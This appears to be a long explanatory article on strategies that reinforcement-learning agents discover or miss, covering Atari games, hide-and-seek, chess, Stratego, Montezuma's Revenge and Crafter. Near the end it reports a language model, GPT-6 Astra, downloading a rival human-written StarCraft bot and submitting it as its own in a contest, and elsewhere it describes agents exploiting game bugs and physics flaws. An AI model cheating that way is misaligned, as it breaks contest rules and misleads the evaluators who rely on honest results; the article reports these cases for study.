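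For Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers trained nearly 1,800 learners, one for each location the agent had visited in each maze. Each learner estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how easily the player can reach its location after a given move. To value an object, the agent multiplies the estimate for the object's location by a weight that the researchers set: 10 for a pellet, 50 for a power pellet, 1,000 for an edible ghost and −1,000 for a dangerous one.

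An example with invented estimates shows what the agent learns and what the weights supply. Suppose a pellet is to the left and a ghost is to the right. The estimates for reaching the pellet are 0.9 after a move left and 0.7 after a move right. For the ghost, they are 0.2 and 0.4.

| | Move left | Move right |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost is edible | 0.9 × 10 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 209 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 407 |
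| Ghost is dangerous | 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −191 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 1,000 = −393 |

The agent goes right to hunt the ghost in one case and left to escape it in the other, although its four learned numbers are the same in both. It has learned how to get to places, and its switch from fleeing to hunting comes entirely from the change in the weight.

The design also leaves out the link between power pellets and hunting ghosts. An object that is not on the screen has a value of zero, so edible ghosts add nothing to the total until a power pellet turns the ghosts blue. The agent therefore values a power pellet only at its own 50 points. It can chase ghosts once they are edible, but these sums give it no reason to eat a power pellet in order to hunt, or to lure ghosts towards one first.

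The agent nevertheless averaged 25,304 points from the normal start of the game, compared with a human score of 15,693, and 23,770 from starting points taken from human play, compared with 15,375. A3C, a standard agent trained on more than five times as many frames, scored 2,423 from the normal start when it also received the positions of the objects, so that information was not enough to explain the difference. The researchers did not report how many ghosts the agent ate or how many levels it cleared, and we can't work this out from the score, because a single fruit can be worth 5,000 points from the seventh level on.

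An early version of the agent had trouble finishing levels. It reached about 10,000 points and then got worse. As its estimates improved, the negative values for ghosts grew to outweigh the few pellets left near the end of a level, so the agent stayed away from the ghosts instead of collecting the pellets. Its ability to finish levels therefore depended partly on a fix by the researchers, who rescaled the total for everything edible to between 0 and 1 and reduced the weight for dangerous ghosts to −10.

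### The score of 999,990

Van Seijen and colleagues also report that their system reached 999,990 points, "the maximum possible score", and they published a video of the game. All points in the game come in multiples of 10, and the score returns to zero at a million, so 999,990 is the highest score the counter can show. The best human score they cite is 266,330.

The agent that averaged 25,304 had help from a component that the researchers added for the record attempt. Whenever the agent got through a level without losing a life, the component stored the sequence of moves. When the same level came up again, the component gave those moves such a high value that the agent repeated them.

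Repeating moves works because the Atari emulator is deterministic. Its random numbers begin from the same seed each time, so the same moves lead to the same game. Researchers often try to prevent this by making the agent wait a random number of frames before it starts. Ms. Pac-Man opens with a pause longer than any of these waits, so every game still starts identically. The agent could replay the levels it had already solved, practise the next one until it solved it, and add the new moves to the recording. It reached 999,990 points in fewer than 3,000 games.

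The researchers acknowledge that this exploits a weakness in how people test agents, and that the stored moves do not generalise. The learners still had to get through each level once, so the record shows that they could do so given enough attempts, but not that the agent could score anything like 999,990 in a game it had not rehearsed. The maximum score is set by the size of the score counter, so reaching it doesn't mean the agent played optimally in any wider sense.

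### Evolved agents in Alien and Q∗bert

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained agents with evolution strategies, without clipping the score, and found other uses of special items. In Space Invaders, their best agent hit every mothership that crossed the top of the screen. In Alien, where one item makes the player invincible for a while, an agent learned to pick up the item, go to the place where enemies appear and destroy them as they arrived. But it kept doing this after the invincibility ended. This resembles the behavior of the Ms. Pac-Man agents that had no information about how long a power pellet would last, and it suggests that the agent had learned where to go after picking up the item but not when to stop.

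In Q∗bert, the player completes a level by hopping around a pyramid of cubes and landing on each one to change its colour. One agent collected some points and then, instead of finishing the level, waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died as well. The agent lost a life, but the points for the enemy were enough to earn a new one, so it could keep repeating the trick.

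This strategy was possible because Chrabaszcz and colleagues, unlike Mnih and colleagues, let a training episode continue after a lost life. They did this so that agents could learn strategies that span several lives. They don't say how often the agent used this one.

Another agent found a bug. After completing the first level, it hopped from cube to cube, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the next level. Instead, the cubes began to blink and the score rose rapidly, to nearly a million points by the time the researchers' limit on game length stopped it.

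The researchers tested this trained network in 30 games with slightly different starts, and it scored poorly in 22 of them. So the bug appeared in 8 of 30 games played by a single network, not in 8 of 30 training runs. The average score of 263,242 supports this count, since it gives a total of about 7.9 million over 30 games, or just under a million for each of the eight.

The researchers trained two other Q∗bert agents with these settings, and neither triggered the bug in testing. The two agents averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points, and a single game of nearly a million would have raised a 30-game average by more than 30,000. Three agents trained with a related evolution strategy averaged 12,775 or less, so they did not trigger it either. The discovery therefore took some luck, and even the network that found the bug could not trigger it reliably.

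The cause remains uncertain, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues say they don't know it. Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade original, said, "This certainly doesn't look right", but he did not know the code of the version the agent had played (BBC, *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q∗bert Atari video game*). In a discussion among Atari enthusiasts started by LS650 (2018, *ai beats qbert in all new way*), one user suspected a fault in the emulator, and another recalled seeing the same thing once on a real console. In 2020, a third suggested that an enemy had landed one row below the pyramid, where the game stored its position in the same piece of memory as the timer for the end-of-level bonus. The timer would then never reach zero and the level would never end, which would explain why the points kept coming. The user had not yet reproduced the bug to check this.

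## Strategies that arose from self-play

Breakout's wall stays the same however well the agent plays, so a strategy that scores well keeps working. Similarly, the Seaquest agents could keep firing from the seabed in every game. In self-play, the opponents learn too, so a strategy that wins now may lose once they adapt to it.

When an opponent's policy changes, the values of the agent's own actions change too, so a previously useless action may become worth learning, such as using a ladder once someone builds a wall. Researchers call the series of problems that competing agents set for one another an autocurriculum. It also helps with exploration, because the agent can beat an opponent of similar strength often enough to learn from winning. But it doesn't guarantee progress, since two learners can cycle through the same strategies, as they might in rock-paper-scissors.

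### Forts, ramps and box surfing

The best-known example is the game of hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated arena with boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents can move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

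A game lasts 240 steps. The seekers cannot move for the first 96, and nobody earns rewards during that time. At each later step, the hiders receive 1 if they are all out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside the play area loses 10. Agents receive no reward directly for using boxes or ramps.

The agents went through six stages. The figure for the last stage comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the figures for the others come from Baker and colleagues.

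| Stage | New behaviour | Total games played (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | under 25 |
| 2 | Hiders build forts from boxes and walls, and lock the boxes | 25 |
| 3 | Seekers push a ramp up to the fort and jump in | 100 |
| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 |
| 5 | Seekers ride on top of a box to reach the fort | 380 |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | 458 |

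These numbers are approximate. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers say that their default model needed 132 million games to reach the fourth stage.

The reward explains the order in which these strategies appeared. A fort that keeps the seekers out for the whole game earns the hiders 144, one for each step after the preparation phase. If a seeker learns to use a ramp, spends 50 steps fetching it, and keeps a hider in view for the remaining 94, the hiders' return falls to 50 − 94 = −44. Locking the ramps out of reach brings the return back to 144. Seekers had little to gain from ramps before there were forts, and hiders had no reason to move the ramps until seekers used them.

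The researchers expected the fourth stage to be the last, but the seekers then learned to "surf" boxes to the fort. "We were not expecting that to happen," Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine. An agent in this simulator moves by applying a force to itself, even when it isn't touching the ground, so a seeker that stands on a box and grips it can move the box along with itself. Boxes are too high to climb unaided, so the seekers took one to the edge of the arena, climbed one of the locked ramps and stepped across onto the box.

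The hiders responded by locking every box, but this only partly worked. Their reward kept falling, which the researchers attributed to teams of one or two hiders not having time to lock them all.

Besides videos, Baker and colleagues had measurements from three training runs of how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many of them the agents locked. Hiders moved and locked far more boxes during the preparation phase once they were building forts, and ramps moved more during the main phase once seekers were using them. The evidence for box surfing is less clear, because box movement increased only slightly and the increase could have other causes. The hiders responded by locking the spare boxes, which is some further evidence of surfing because it would achieve little if seekers weren't using those boxes.

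Packt Hub lists three other faults in the simulation that OpenAI found the agents exploiting. Hiders exploited the way objects collide to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. When there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally took a box and ran away with it endlessly. A learning agent does not distinguish flaws in the physics from the game's other rules, and the same was true of the bug in Q∗bert. OpenAI says its researchers did not know that their environment supported some of the six main strategies.

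### What the hide-and-seek designers supplied

The forts count as unprogrammed, but they depend heavily on the lock action, since without it the seekers could pull the boxes away. The agents also received the position, speed and size of each visible object, so they did not have to work these out from an image. During training, the network that estimated future reward received information about the whole arena, including what was hidden from the agent. When the researchers removed this extra information, agents never progressed beyond using ramps with the same amount of computation.

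Competition alone was not enough to produce the later strategies, which also depended on the variety of the arenas and the scale of training. All six stages appeared when everything was randomised, but only four appeared without walls. Only two appeared with one agent on each side, no walls, and the same boxes in the same places every time. When the researchers cut the amount of play used for each update to a quarter of its normal size, agents never learned to defend against ramps.

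In one variant of the game, three hiders had seven long boxes to protect 50 food pellets from two seekers. The seekers earned a reward of 3 for each pellet they collected, and the hiders lost the same amount. The hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes, though the researchers had hoped to see a large fort around the food. While two hiders pushed, the third followed at a distance, then quickly brought up a box without blocking its teammates' way out.

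This plan was better than the one the researchers had in mind, since two seekers take up less space than 50 pellets. It depended on a rule that the researchers had written for another purpose, to give the hiders a head start.

The agents' skill at building did not transfer well to a new building task. Baker and colleagues gave trained hide-and-seek agents the task of building a shelter around a cylinder and let them continue learning. These agents reached the same final reward as agents that started from scratch, but slightly more slowly. Hide-and-seek training helped a little on three of the other four tests. The researchers suspect that what the agents had learned was too closely tied to the original game to be easily reused.

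### Chess openings in AlphaZero's games

Chess, unlike hide-and-seek, has centuries of expert play to compare agents with. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) looked for the twelve most common human openings in the games AlphaZero played against itself. AlphaZero played each of them often at some point in its training. It had no human games to copy, so it must have found them through play.

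Some of these openings are short enough to occur by chance. The French Defence begins with White moving the king's pawn two squares and Black moving the king's pawn one. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, so random players would start this way in one game out of 400. Early in training, AlphaZero played the French far more often than that, but it later largely stopped playing it.

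A rise and fall like this shows that the program's preferences changed, but not exactly why. The French becomes rarer if Black finds a better reply or if White stops opening with the king's pawn. To tell these causes apart, an evaluator would have to count Black's replies only in games where White opened with the king's pawn.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) compared AlphaZero's first moves with the historical record of human play. Early human players overwhelmingly opened with the king's pawn, and later players gradually took up other moves. AlphaZero instead began by trying every first move about equally and then settled on a few. It still reached many of the same openings as human players.

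Self-play can also produce strategies that differ from human practice. Shogi players usually avoid moving the king to the middle of the board, but according to Quanta Magazine, an AI system beat human opponents by doing so.

### Tactics in Capture the Flag

Openings are easy to count because they have names and fixed moves, but researchers studying teamwork in a fast three-dimensional game first have to decide what to count. In *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (2019), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents on Capture the Flag, in which each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base. The agents saw only the screen and trained in a population, with and against one another.

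To find out what information about the game the agents' networks held, the researchers tested whether a simple classifier could answer 200 yes-or-no questions from a network's activity, such as whether the agent's teammate had the flag. To find tactics, they used a program that grouped stretches of play by similarity, without predefined categories. Among the groups, they recognised defending the home base, waiting in the opponents' base and following a teammate. Following a teammate became less common later in training, as the agents learned to divide up the work.

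This method is less open to wishful thinking than picking out clips, because the program forms the groups before anyone names them. The names are still the researchers' interpretation. For example, two agents running close together may be following each other or just heading for the same flag.

The agents also got more guidance from their rewards than the hiders did, because they earned rewards for events along the way, such as picking up a flag. An evolutionary process adjusted how much each event counted. Baker and colleagues point out that their experiment did not use evolved rewards. The agents still discovered the strategy of waiting in the opponents' base, but the reward for picking up flags made it easier to find.

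### Bluffing in Stratego

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, including a Flag, some Bombs and soldiers of different ranks. A player wins by capturing the enemy's Flag. Players can see where the enemy pieces are but learn what a piece is only when it fights, so a weak piece can pass for a strong one.

A short calculation shows why an agent might learn to bluff without anyone teaching it. Suppose a hidden piece advances on a defender, and that it is strong with probability p. If the defender stays and fights, it loses 10 points' worth of material to a strong piece and gains 5 from a weak one. If it retreats, it loses 1 point's worth of position. Fighting returns on average

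5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p,

which is worse than −1 whenever p is above 0.4. The defender should therefore retreat even if almost three in five of the advancing pieces are weak. A player who advances only with strong pieces is giving up free gains, and one who bluffs more often than three times in five will be caught. (These figures are invented, but any hidden-information game with threats has some balance of this kind.) A reward for winning is enough to favour bluffing, in the right proportion.

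*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego system that learned entirely from self-play. One network arranges the pieces at the start and another chooses the moves. Both learn from whether each game ends in a win, loss or draw. Training took 163 million games and one week on 16 graphics processors. DeepNash, an earlier system from DeepMind, used about 5.5 billion games and did not reach the level of the best human players.

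The main difficulty was keeping self-play stable. When information is hidden, each change in one player's strategy changes what the other should do, and learning can cycle or break down. The researchers dealt with this by gradually reducing an initially strong reward for varied play and by making the updates smaller as training went on. When they withdrew the reward too quickly, the agent improved fast at first, but then its play became predictable and often easy to exploit, since an agent that always does the same thing with the same piece cannot bluff.

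A third network estimates the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. The researchers trained it on self-play games, where the true identities are known, to predict each piece from what a player can see. It predicts the pieces one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account. Before every move in a match, Ataraxos uses this network to generate many possible versions of the opponent's army. It plays out each candidate move against them, up to 40 moves ahead, and shifts its probabilities towards the moves that turn out well. It then picks its move at random according to the new probabilities.

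The researchers measured the benefit of searching ahead in Elo, a rating scale on which a 100-point lead means scoring about 64%. Ataraxos rated 2,095 without search and 2,218 with it. When they replaced the trained estimates of hidden pieces with estimates that assume a randomly playing opponent, it rated 2,148 with search. More than half the benefit of search therefore seems to depend on good guesses about the hidden pieces, although the margins of error for the two ratings with search overlap slightly.

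Ataraxos then won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer knew the system would not adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and the researchers paid him extra for each win or draw. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees. These results make an obvious weakness unlikely, but they don't measure exploitability, because a human opponent may not find the best response.

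The paper describes several ways in which Ataraxos plays differently from the best human players:

- It puts valuable pieces at or near the front more often, and Bombs further forward.
- It puts its Flag in a back corner more often, a position that people consider hard to defend. About two-thirds of the time, it surrounds the Flag with Bombs.
- It uses some common bluffs less than people do, and others that people think are too risky to try.
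- It keeps its Scouts, weak pieces that can cross the board in one move, until late in the game.
- When it is behind, it stalls and harasses its opponent in ways that some players find rude.

The evidence for the setups is stronger than the evidence for the bluffs. The researchers could calculate from the network how often it puts each piece on each square, whereas the accounts of bluffing are players' impressions. The players also said that Ataraxos seemed uncannily lucky because its gambles always succeeded. They could have had that impression because Ataraxos estimated hidden pieces well, or because they remembered the gambles that worked and forgot the ones that failed.

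The researchers describe the training as *tabula rasa*, the phrase that Marcus objected to when DeepMind used it. Ataraxos started without human games, but its designers gave it carefully chosen inputs. For each piece on the board, the move network receives a record of which enemy pieces it has threatened, run away from, protected others against or declined to attack. Experienced players use clues like these to work out what a piece is. The same record covers the system's own pieces, so the network can account for what each one has already revealed. These inputs make bluffing easier to learn, but they do not specify when to bluff, and the system receives no direct reward for bluffing.

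In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent to play a real-time strategy game that also has hidden information, with only wins and losses as feedback. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The agent is clearly very strong, but we can't tell from these scores which strategies it uses, because many different strategies could have produced them.

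### A language model that borrowed a StarCraft bot

An incident from October 2026 is a different kind of evidence from these cases, though it looks similar. In *StarSkirmish Bench*, McPheeters (2026) describes a contest in which language models write programs, or bots, that play the strategy game StarCraft: Brood War. Each model gets an hour to write its bot and can test it in practice games. During one event, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra kept losing to bots written by people. In *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat*, Kotzer (2026) reports that the model then downloaded Stardust, one of the strongest human-written bots, and brought it into the contest. McPheeters, who runs the contest, put Astra's own code back and let it continue.

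Copying Stardust would have been a large improvement. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), published two weeks later, reported that Astra's bots did better than those of any other model but won only 7% of their games against Stardust and two other leading human-written bots.

The hiders learned to build forts because, over millions of games, forts raised their reward. Astra did not learn to download Stardust this way. It is a general-purpose model that had already learned from a great deal of human writing, and it was writing a program to play StarCraft, not playing the game itself. Downloading a rival's code is also not a move in StarCraft, whereas box surfing used only the controls that the seekers had been given. The incident is therefore evidence about how a language model carries out a task when it has access to a computer. It doesn't show which strategies an agent would discover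 by training on StarCraft itself.

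## Strategies that agents miss, and why

Agents sometimes fail to learn a strategy even though the reward favours it. The Kangaroo agents, for example, never learned to climb, even in a version of the game with nobody to fight. The likely causes are failures of exploration, where the agent never comes across the reward during training, and failures of credit assignment, where it receives the reward but doesn't learn which of its earlier choices led to it.

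Exploration gets harder very quickly as the required sequence of moves gets longer. Atari games have up to 18 actions. If a reward needs ten particular actions in a row, random play succeeds with probability (1/18)¹⁰, or about 3 times in 10 trillion attempts. An agent that trains for 200 million frames makes 50 million decisions. Even if each decision began a new attempt, the chance of a single success would be about 1 in 70,000.

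Credit assignment gets harder as the delay between a choice and its reward grows. In the three-room game, the agent had to reach the chest three times before its estimated value of walking on from the Gate rose above zero, because each trip passed the value back by one step. With the same method, the agent would need hundreds of trips to credit a choice made 600 decisions before the reward. At γ = 0.99, discounting also removes almost all the value of such a distant reward.

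### The first key in Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a pyramid of 24 rooms full of traps. To score at all, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down another ladder, jump over an enemy and climb a third ladder to a key. DQN, the 2015 Atari agent, still scored 0 after 200 million frames.

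Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, estimate that reaching the key takes about 70 decisions. Many slightly different routes would work, so the player doesn't need 70 exact actions. But even if half the actions were acceptable at every step, random play would reach the key only about once in a billion trillion attempts.

The rest of the level also requires credit assignment. To finish the level, a player has to collect three of the four keys and save two of them until the third-to-last room. A player who uses a key too soon therefore faces the consequences many rooms later.

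A common remedy is to reward the agent for novelty. In random network distillation (RND), one network learns to predict the output of a second network, whose settings are random and never change. Its predictions improve for screens that the agent sees often, so a large error suggests that a screen is new. The agent receives the error as a bonus. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) reports that RND averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge. The usual figure for an average human player is 4,753.

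### Go-Explore

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue in *First return, then explore* that earlier methods suffered from detachment and derailment. Detachment means losing track of a promising place. For example, if an agent explores the start of one corridor and then turns to another, it has already used up the novelty bonus at the first corridor's entrance, so it may have no incentive to go back and see the rest.

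Derailment happens when an agent fails to get back to a promising place because it keeps exploring on the way. If it makes one decision in ten at random, and any random action spoils the route, it will complete a 70-decision route about once in 1,600 attempts.

The Go-Explore method keeps an archive of situations it has reached. It picks one from the archive, returns to it, takes up to 100 random actions from there, and adds any new situations to the archive. To keep the archive small, it reduces each screen to a coarse grey image and treats screens with the same image as one situation. It returns to a situation by loading a saved state of the emulator, so it can't fail on the way back.

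This search produces a recording of successful moves, not a policy that can cope with surprises. In a second phase, a learning agent practises from near the end of the recording and then from earlier and earlier points, a curriculum like the one for the three-room game. This also makes credit assignment easier, because the agent has already learned to play from the later points. The researchers made the emulator sometimes repeat the previous action instead of performing the one the agent chose, a standard precaution known as "sticky actions", so an agent can't succeed just by replaying fixed moves.

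The resulting agents averaged 43,791 points. When the researchers replaced the coarse images with hand-written features (the room, the player's position, the level and the keys held), the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. Nobody demonstrated a route, so the agents' routes still count as unprogrammed. But the researchers helped the search a great deal by specifying, through the features, which differences between situations mattered.

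Loading saved states was not essential. Another version of the agent learned to return to earlier situations by playing, and it averaged 97,728 points, though it still used the hand-written features.

### Agent57 and the long wait for a reward

Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, used neither saved states nor hand-written features. Their agent adds a novelty reward to the reward from the game:

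total reward = game reward + β × novelty reward

The novelty reward is high for screens unlike those seen earlier in the episode, and higher if they have also been rare throughout training. The agent learns 32 policies, each with its own β and its own discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.9999. At the start of each episode, a controller chooses one, usually one that has recently scored well. In several games, the agent began with policies that explored a lot and later moved to ones that gave more weight to the score and to distant rewards.

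Rewarding an agent for novelty can conflict with the game's own goal. "Agent57: Outperforming the Atari Human Benchmark" shows this with an empty room in which touching a coin earns 1 point and ends the game. A policy rewarded mainly for novelty does best by avoiding the coin and visiting every other square. Agent57's predecessor used one network for both the novelty reward and the game's reward. As the novelty reward grew, even the policy meant to ignore novelty had trouble collecting the coin. Agent57 uses a separate network for each reward, which made it much more reliable.

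Agent57 needed more than 5 billion frames, or over two and a half years of continuous play, to beat the human benchmark in Montezuma's Revenge. Ecoffet and colleagues also object that Agent57 was tested mostly in deterministic games. The Ms. Pac-Man agent that reached 999,990 points showed how much an agent can gain from determinism. MEME, the successor to Agent57, averaged 9,429 points in Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, which add randomness by sometimes repeating the agent's previous action.

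Skiing took Agent57 even longer, at 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play. The player skis downhill through gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the time. The only reward comes at the end and depends on the total time. Finding a reward is easy, but it's hard to tell which of many earlier moves raised or lowered it. A discount factor of 0.9999 helps, because a reward one minute away keeps about 91% of its value, compared with 0.01% for a discount factor of 0.99. An earlier agent with the same discount factor of 0.9999 also beat the human benchmark in Skiing, but it became unstable when the researchers used that setting for every game.

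### Where Montezuma's Revenge stands in 2026

Mhammedi and Cohan showed how far a search can get with saved states but no hand-written features. Their method, GowU, runs groups of copies of the game in parallel. It picks a random action for each copy and mostly repeats it for a short while. When the player dies in a copy, GowU restarts that copy from the surviving one with the most points, breaking ties by choosing the one in the most novel situation. As in Go-Explore, a learning agent then practises backwards from the successful runs.

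The final agents averaged 196,312 points, more than four times Go-Explore's score without hand-written features. They had a little game-specific help, because the researchers stopped the search from exploiting a newly discovered bug in the game by treating the bug as a death. Each final agent learned from ten searches of 400 million frames, and the researchers say the second phase needed far more play than the first.

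Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, plays one copy of the game from the start for 200 million frames. It learns skills without using the score. One network learns features of the game that change slowly as the agent moves, such as which part of the map it is in. For each of five features, the agent learns one skill that increases it and another that decreases it. It then chooses among these ten skills and the 18 ordinary actions. A skill lasts five decisions on average, so the 70 decisions needed to reach the first key could become about 14 choices.

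Wayfarer averaged 4,187 points over five training runs, slightly below the human average, although its median run scored 5,108. Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN, averaged 40. Wayfarer could also use skills from the first room in rooms it had never visited, where it moved along ropes and down ladders while avoiding skulls.

The table compares these results and shows what each kind of help made possible. It can't show which learning method is best, because the agents had very different amounts of training.

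| Agent | Loads saved states | Hand-written features | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | no | no | 0 |
| Wayfarer | no | no | 4,187 |
| RND | no | no | 8,152 |
| MEME | no | no | 9,429 |
| Go-Explore | yes | no | 43,791 |
| GowU | yes | no | 196,312 |
| Go-Explore, returning by playing | no | yes | 97,728 |
| Go-Explore | yes | yes | 1,731,645 |

Whether agents have mastered Montezuma's Revenge therefore depends on the help allowed. Agents given both kinds of help beat the human record. GowU, given only saved states, scored about a sixth of that record. DQN and Rainbow, which had neither kind, scored almost nothing. BYOL-Hindsight, a novelty-seeking agent, has the highest average that Mhammedi and Cohan list for an agent without either kind of help, at about 14,500, or roughly three times the human average.

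Better exploration also doesn't guarantee better credit assignment. Wayfarer averaged −29,709 in Skiing, far worse than random play at −17,098. Its discount factor of 0.99 may be part of the reason, because it reduces a 5,000-point penalty one minute away to about 0.6 points and a 30,000-point penalty five minutes away to practically nothing. An agent can therefore improve its discounted return by delaying the finish, even though this ruins its score.

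A better exploration signal may also leave the score in a particular game unchanged. In *TopoExplore*, Carlson (2026) added a bonus to Go-Explore for places next to a region that the agent had walked around but not entered. With the bonus, the agent found the goal in 167 of 189 small test worlds, up from 152. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent usually entered a surrounded room sooner, but such rooms are so rare that its score didn't change.

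### Using a checklist to find what is missing

An agent can earn a good score and still lack many skills. In *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, Hafner (2021) introduced Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft with a checklist of 22 achievements. The player gathers materials, makes tools, finds food and water, and fights monsters in a new world each episode. Each achievement earns 1 point the first time it happens in an episode. The player also loses 0.1 points for each health point lost and gains 0.1 for each one regained.

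The table shows how often three kinds of player unlocked some of these achievements. DreamerV2 is an agent that learns a model of the game and uses it to plan. Its figures cover all the episodes in its first million steps, including the earliest, so they understate how well it played by the end. The human figures come from 100 games played by five experienced players.

| Achievement | Random play | DreamerV2 | Human experts |
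|---|---|---|---|
| Wake up after sleeping | 93.6% | 92.8% | 73% |
| Collect wood | 24.4% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Plant a sapling | 44.6% | 84.4% | 24% |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | 0.3% | 59.6% | 100% |
| Collect stone | 0% | 42.7% | 100% |
| Collect coal | 0% | 14.7% | 86% |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 0% | 0.2% | 78% |
| Eat a grown plant | 0% | 0.1% | 8% |
| Collect iron | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Collect a diamond | 0% | 0% | 12% |

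The column for random play shows that waking up after sleeping is no sign of skill. It also helps to compare each achievement with the one it depends on. DreamerV2 collected stone in 42.7% of episodes but made a stone pickaxe in only 0.2%, or about one in 200 of the episodes in which it had stone. The human players always collected stone and made the pickaxe 78% of the time. Iron can be mined only with a stone pickaxe, so the zero for iron mostly reflects the missing tool. To test whether the agent can find iron, an evaluator should start it with the pickaxe.

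The figures for plants suggest that DreamerV2 had trouble with delayed rewards. It planted a sapling in most episodes but ate a grown plant in only about one in 800 of them, while human players ate one in a third of the games in which they planted. The agent gets a point immediately for planting, but it gets the reward for eating only if it protects the plant from monsters for the hundreds of steps the plant takes to ripen. The agent hardly ever received that reward, so exploration was also part of the problem.

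### Shelters, tunnels and farms

When Hafner trained DreamerV2 for 50 million steps instead of 1 million, it made stone tools and occasionally iron ones. It also did things not on the checklist. It dug tunnels, built bridges across lakes and blocked skeletons' arrows with stones. At night it hid from zombies in caves, sometimes digging its own and closing the entrance. It sometimes planted many saplings together, defended them and ate the fruit.

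The agent received no direct reward for these behaviours, but they can increase its reward. A shelter prevents the loss of health points and keeps the agent alive to unlock more achievements. Only a single sapling earns a point, but a farm provides a steady supply of food. Hafner reports these behaviours from watching the agent and doesn't say how often they occurred, so we know the agent could produce them but not how reliably.

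More recent agents have shown similar behaviour. *CrafterDojo* (2025) describes an expert agent that builds a shelter on water when it needs to sleep, and crosses lakes by placing stones and removing them to leave a path. The paper reports that adding a penalty for dying made a large difference. The agent then lived longer and scored higher on the checklist, instead of letting episodes end early once there was nothing left to unlock.

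Craftax is a much larger version of Crafter with several underground levels, and agents miss more of it. *Craftax* (2024) reports that a PPO agent with a memory never got into the gnomish mines, one of those levels, even after training for 10 billion steps. The agent did little better than it had after 1 billion steps.

*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) tested agents that are given a particular goal, and found many goals in Craftax that no method ever achieved. Since these agents were told what to aim for, a competing source of points is less likely to explain their failures.

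A checklist can reveal only the gaps its author thought of. Crafter's success rates would not have shown the farms and bridges, so an evaluator also needs to watch the agent play.

### Exploring without a set goal

Agents can also explore without any reward from the game. Hafner tested one such agent, Plan2Explore, in Crafter. It looks for situations from which it expects to learn the most. It collected wood in 46.8% of episodes, about twice as often as random play, but stone in only 0.5%. Exploring this way helped with the simplest achievements but very little with those that need several steps.

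Wayfarer's skills are a more encouraging example, because the agent learns them without using the score. In the detective game Private Eye, finding a gun takes about 600 correct decisions, and early in training a single skill led the agent to it. Lintunen and Machado had to stop the skill from ending at random to see this, so the result doesn't show how the agent normally used the skill.

In October 2026, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT (*Is this machine playing?*, 2026) put 13 separate agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island for 30 hours each. The island had hills, twelve blocks, a rock and a ring, but no score or task. The agents read text descriptions of the world and could move, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. Every hour, the researchers reset the island and cleared the agent's working context, but the agent kept its written notes.

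The agents built towers, climbed hills, drew patterns with blocks and invented versions of basketball and bowling. The researchers then gave them four tasks and compared them with 13 new agents that had no notes from the island:

- When asked to build as many five-block towers as possible, 8 of the 13 experienced agents built more than two, compared with 2 of the 13 new ones. The island starts with only enough blocks for two towers, so the agents had to know that throwing the rock hard creates more.
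- When asked to put objects on the Spire, the island's highest point, experienced agents averaged 10.3 objects and new ones 3.5.
- When asked to throw a block onto the Spire without climbing, three experienced agents failed, compared with more than half of the new ones.
- When asked to build the tallest tower, the two groups did about equally well.

The researchers had hidden the trick with the rock for agents to find. But six agents also discovered that a block flies much higher if they throw it mid-jump, which the designers hadn't known. Erasing this technique from one agent's notes increased the time it needed to land a block on the Spire from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. This is good evidence that the agent was using what it had learned on the island.

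The study doesn't show that free play works better than practice with a goal, because no group spent 30 hours on assigned tasks. The agents' model had already learned about basketball from human writing, and its instructions described it as curious and easily bored. Only its notes changed on the island, so it didn't learn by reinforcement there. Begeek's *Des agents IA découvrent seuls des stratégies* (2026) reports that Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at UC Berkeley, was impressed but wanted more evidence about the thinking behind the behaviour.

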